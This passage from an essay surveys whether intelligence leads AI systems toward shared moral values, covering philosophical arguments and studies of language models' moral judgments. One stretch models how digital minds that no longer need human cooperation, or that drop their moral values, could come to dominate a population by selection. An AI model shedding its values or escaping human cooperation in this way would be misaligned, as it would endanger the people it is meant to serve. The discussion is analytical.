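Heylighen thinks the thesis doesn't apply to large language models. He argues that a mind without values couldn't tell which possibilities were worth considering. Even a game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Animals avoid this problem because their values direct their attention to what matters to them. Language models avoid it by learning to predict which words people are likely to write next, so they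 pick up human values along with human knowledge. A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly not write that it is fine.

Heylighen gives a good reason to think that an intelligent agent needs *some* values to guide its attention, but not that it needs ours. A chess program has to prefer some positions to others, and a paperclip maker could likewise be excellent at judging what is relevant to making paperclips. His point about language models also depends on what people have written. A model that learned only from texts by defenders of slavery would probably complete sentences about slavery very differently.

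Other writers are more hopeful that different kinds of mind would agree. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares morality with mathematics, where a human, an AI system and an extraterrestrial should all accept the same correct proof. If there are moral truths of this kind, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI systems would agree about them. She doesn't think this is certain, because how anyone discovers such truths is an open question. Lu similarly thinks that an AI system that could reflect on its own principles might come to share some universal moral judgments with us, if there are any. Lu adds that disagreement between humans and AI systems wouldn't show that there are no universal moral truths, because one side might be mistaken.

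Agreement might also arise without moral facts. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies separately because both had to swim fast. Sekatskaya suggests that social beings might likewise arrive at similar norms because they all need to cooperate. For example, any social species is likely to forbid killing group members, because groups without such a rule tend to die out.

Human reflection may also have a common direction. People who think hard about a moral question often reach a view that they could have defended to their earlier selves. We also tend to put more trust in people who have thought about a question for years. If reflection has a common direction across very different human cultures, it would be a little surprising if only humans shared it. But humans share a long evolutionary history and have influenced one another for thousands of years, so their agreement is weaker evidence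 of how a Martian would reflect.

Norms that arise from the need to cooperate wouldn't protect humans from a digital mind that no longer needed their cooperation. Sekatskaya answers that an agent with a moral sense would want to keep it. If a pill would make you stop caring about babies, and perhaps enjoy killing them, you would refuse it even for a reward, because you care about babies now. She thinks a digital mind that really identified with its moral values would likewise not delete them, even if it could rewrite itself.

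This is a good reply to the worry that every intelligent mind would choose to become ruthless, but it doesn't deal with selection. Suppose one mind in 1,000 takes the pill, and each month the minds that refused leave 95 copies for every 100 left by the same number of ruthless minds. The ruthless mind's descendants will make up half of the population after a little over eleven years. This can happen without any mind changing its values. Sekatskaya expects norms of cooperation to last only where cooperation benefits everyone, which would require that ruthlessness bring no advantage.

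Moorhouse and MacAskill say that even if nearly everyone had the same moral view, evolutionary forces might determine what happened instead of anyone's choices. They list this among the things that could prevent a good future.

### Do AI models' values become more alike?

We can't yet observe populations of competing digital minds, but researchers can ask AI systems from different companies moral questions. If the systems agreed more as they became more capable, this might suggest that intelligence leads to shared values.

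The best-known study is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred and checked whether the answers were consistent, for example whether a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. The main result, as summarised in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), is that models develop more coherent value systems as they become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also reported that more capable models had more similar preferences.

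The main result does not by itself give us reason to expect agreement, because Caligula's values are coherent too. A model that has to choose between two outcomes will pick one even if it has no preference, so some patterns in its answers may come from how the researchers asked.

Other studies reached different conclusions. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, 2025) compared models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, and found their ethical judgments "broadly convergent". The models tended to stress reducing harm, fairness and the circumstances of each case.

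In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) used Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which explains moral judgments by a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. He compared many models' answers to a questionnaire with those of a nationally representative sample of people. The models differed from one another and from the people in which foundations they relied on, and these differences were larger for more capable models.

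The two findings may be compatible. Ethicists often agree about which acts are wrong but not about why, and models might similarly give the same verdicts while weighting loyalty or fairness differently. What such tests measure is also unclear. Neuman notes that researchers have no settled way to tell whether a model's account of its reasons describes how it reached its answer, justifies the answer afterwards or is just role-play.

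*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Larger models' choices were slightly closer to those of humans. The distance shrank in proportion to the model's size to the power of 0.1, so a model would have to be about a thousand times larger to halve it. Larger models also differed less from one another in how closely they matched humans. The paper suggests that they may be approaching a more universal moral profile that reflects their training data, or may just be more predictable, without coming to share a single set of values.

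Even if all of these studies had found that models were becoming more alike, it would be weak evidence that intelligence leads to moral truth. The models aren't independent judges, for several reasons:

- Companies train them on much of the same text from the internet. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training on mostly English text can skew models toward the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, perhaps even when they also learn other languages.
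- Companies then adjust the models to give answers that human raters like, and the raters may like similar things.
- Companies also sometimes train a new model on the answers of an older one, so that one model copies another quite literally.

A larger model may have learned more accurately what people tend to write about ethics. That would bring its ethical views closer to those of other large models, whether or not what people write is true.

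For the same reasons, the differences Kirgis found aren't strong evidence against convergence. Companies make different choices about how their models should behave, and a model's answers to a questionnaire may reflect those choices more than any reasoning about ethics. Lu thinks current models have no ethics of their own, because they can't work out for themselves which principles they should follow.

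A better experiment would train several models on texts from traditions that had little contact, such as ancient Greek and classical Chinese writing, without human feedback on moral questions, and then have each model reflect separately. If models that began by defending slavery came to reject it, copying would be a much less likely explanation. But humans would still have written all the texts, so the models could agree because of something humans share and the Martian lacks.
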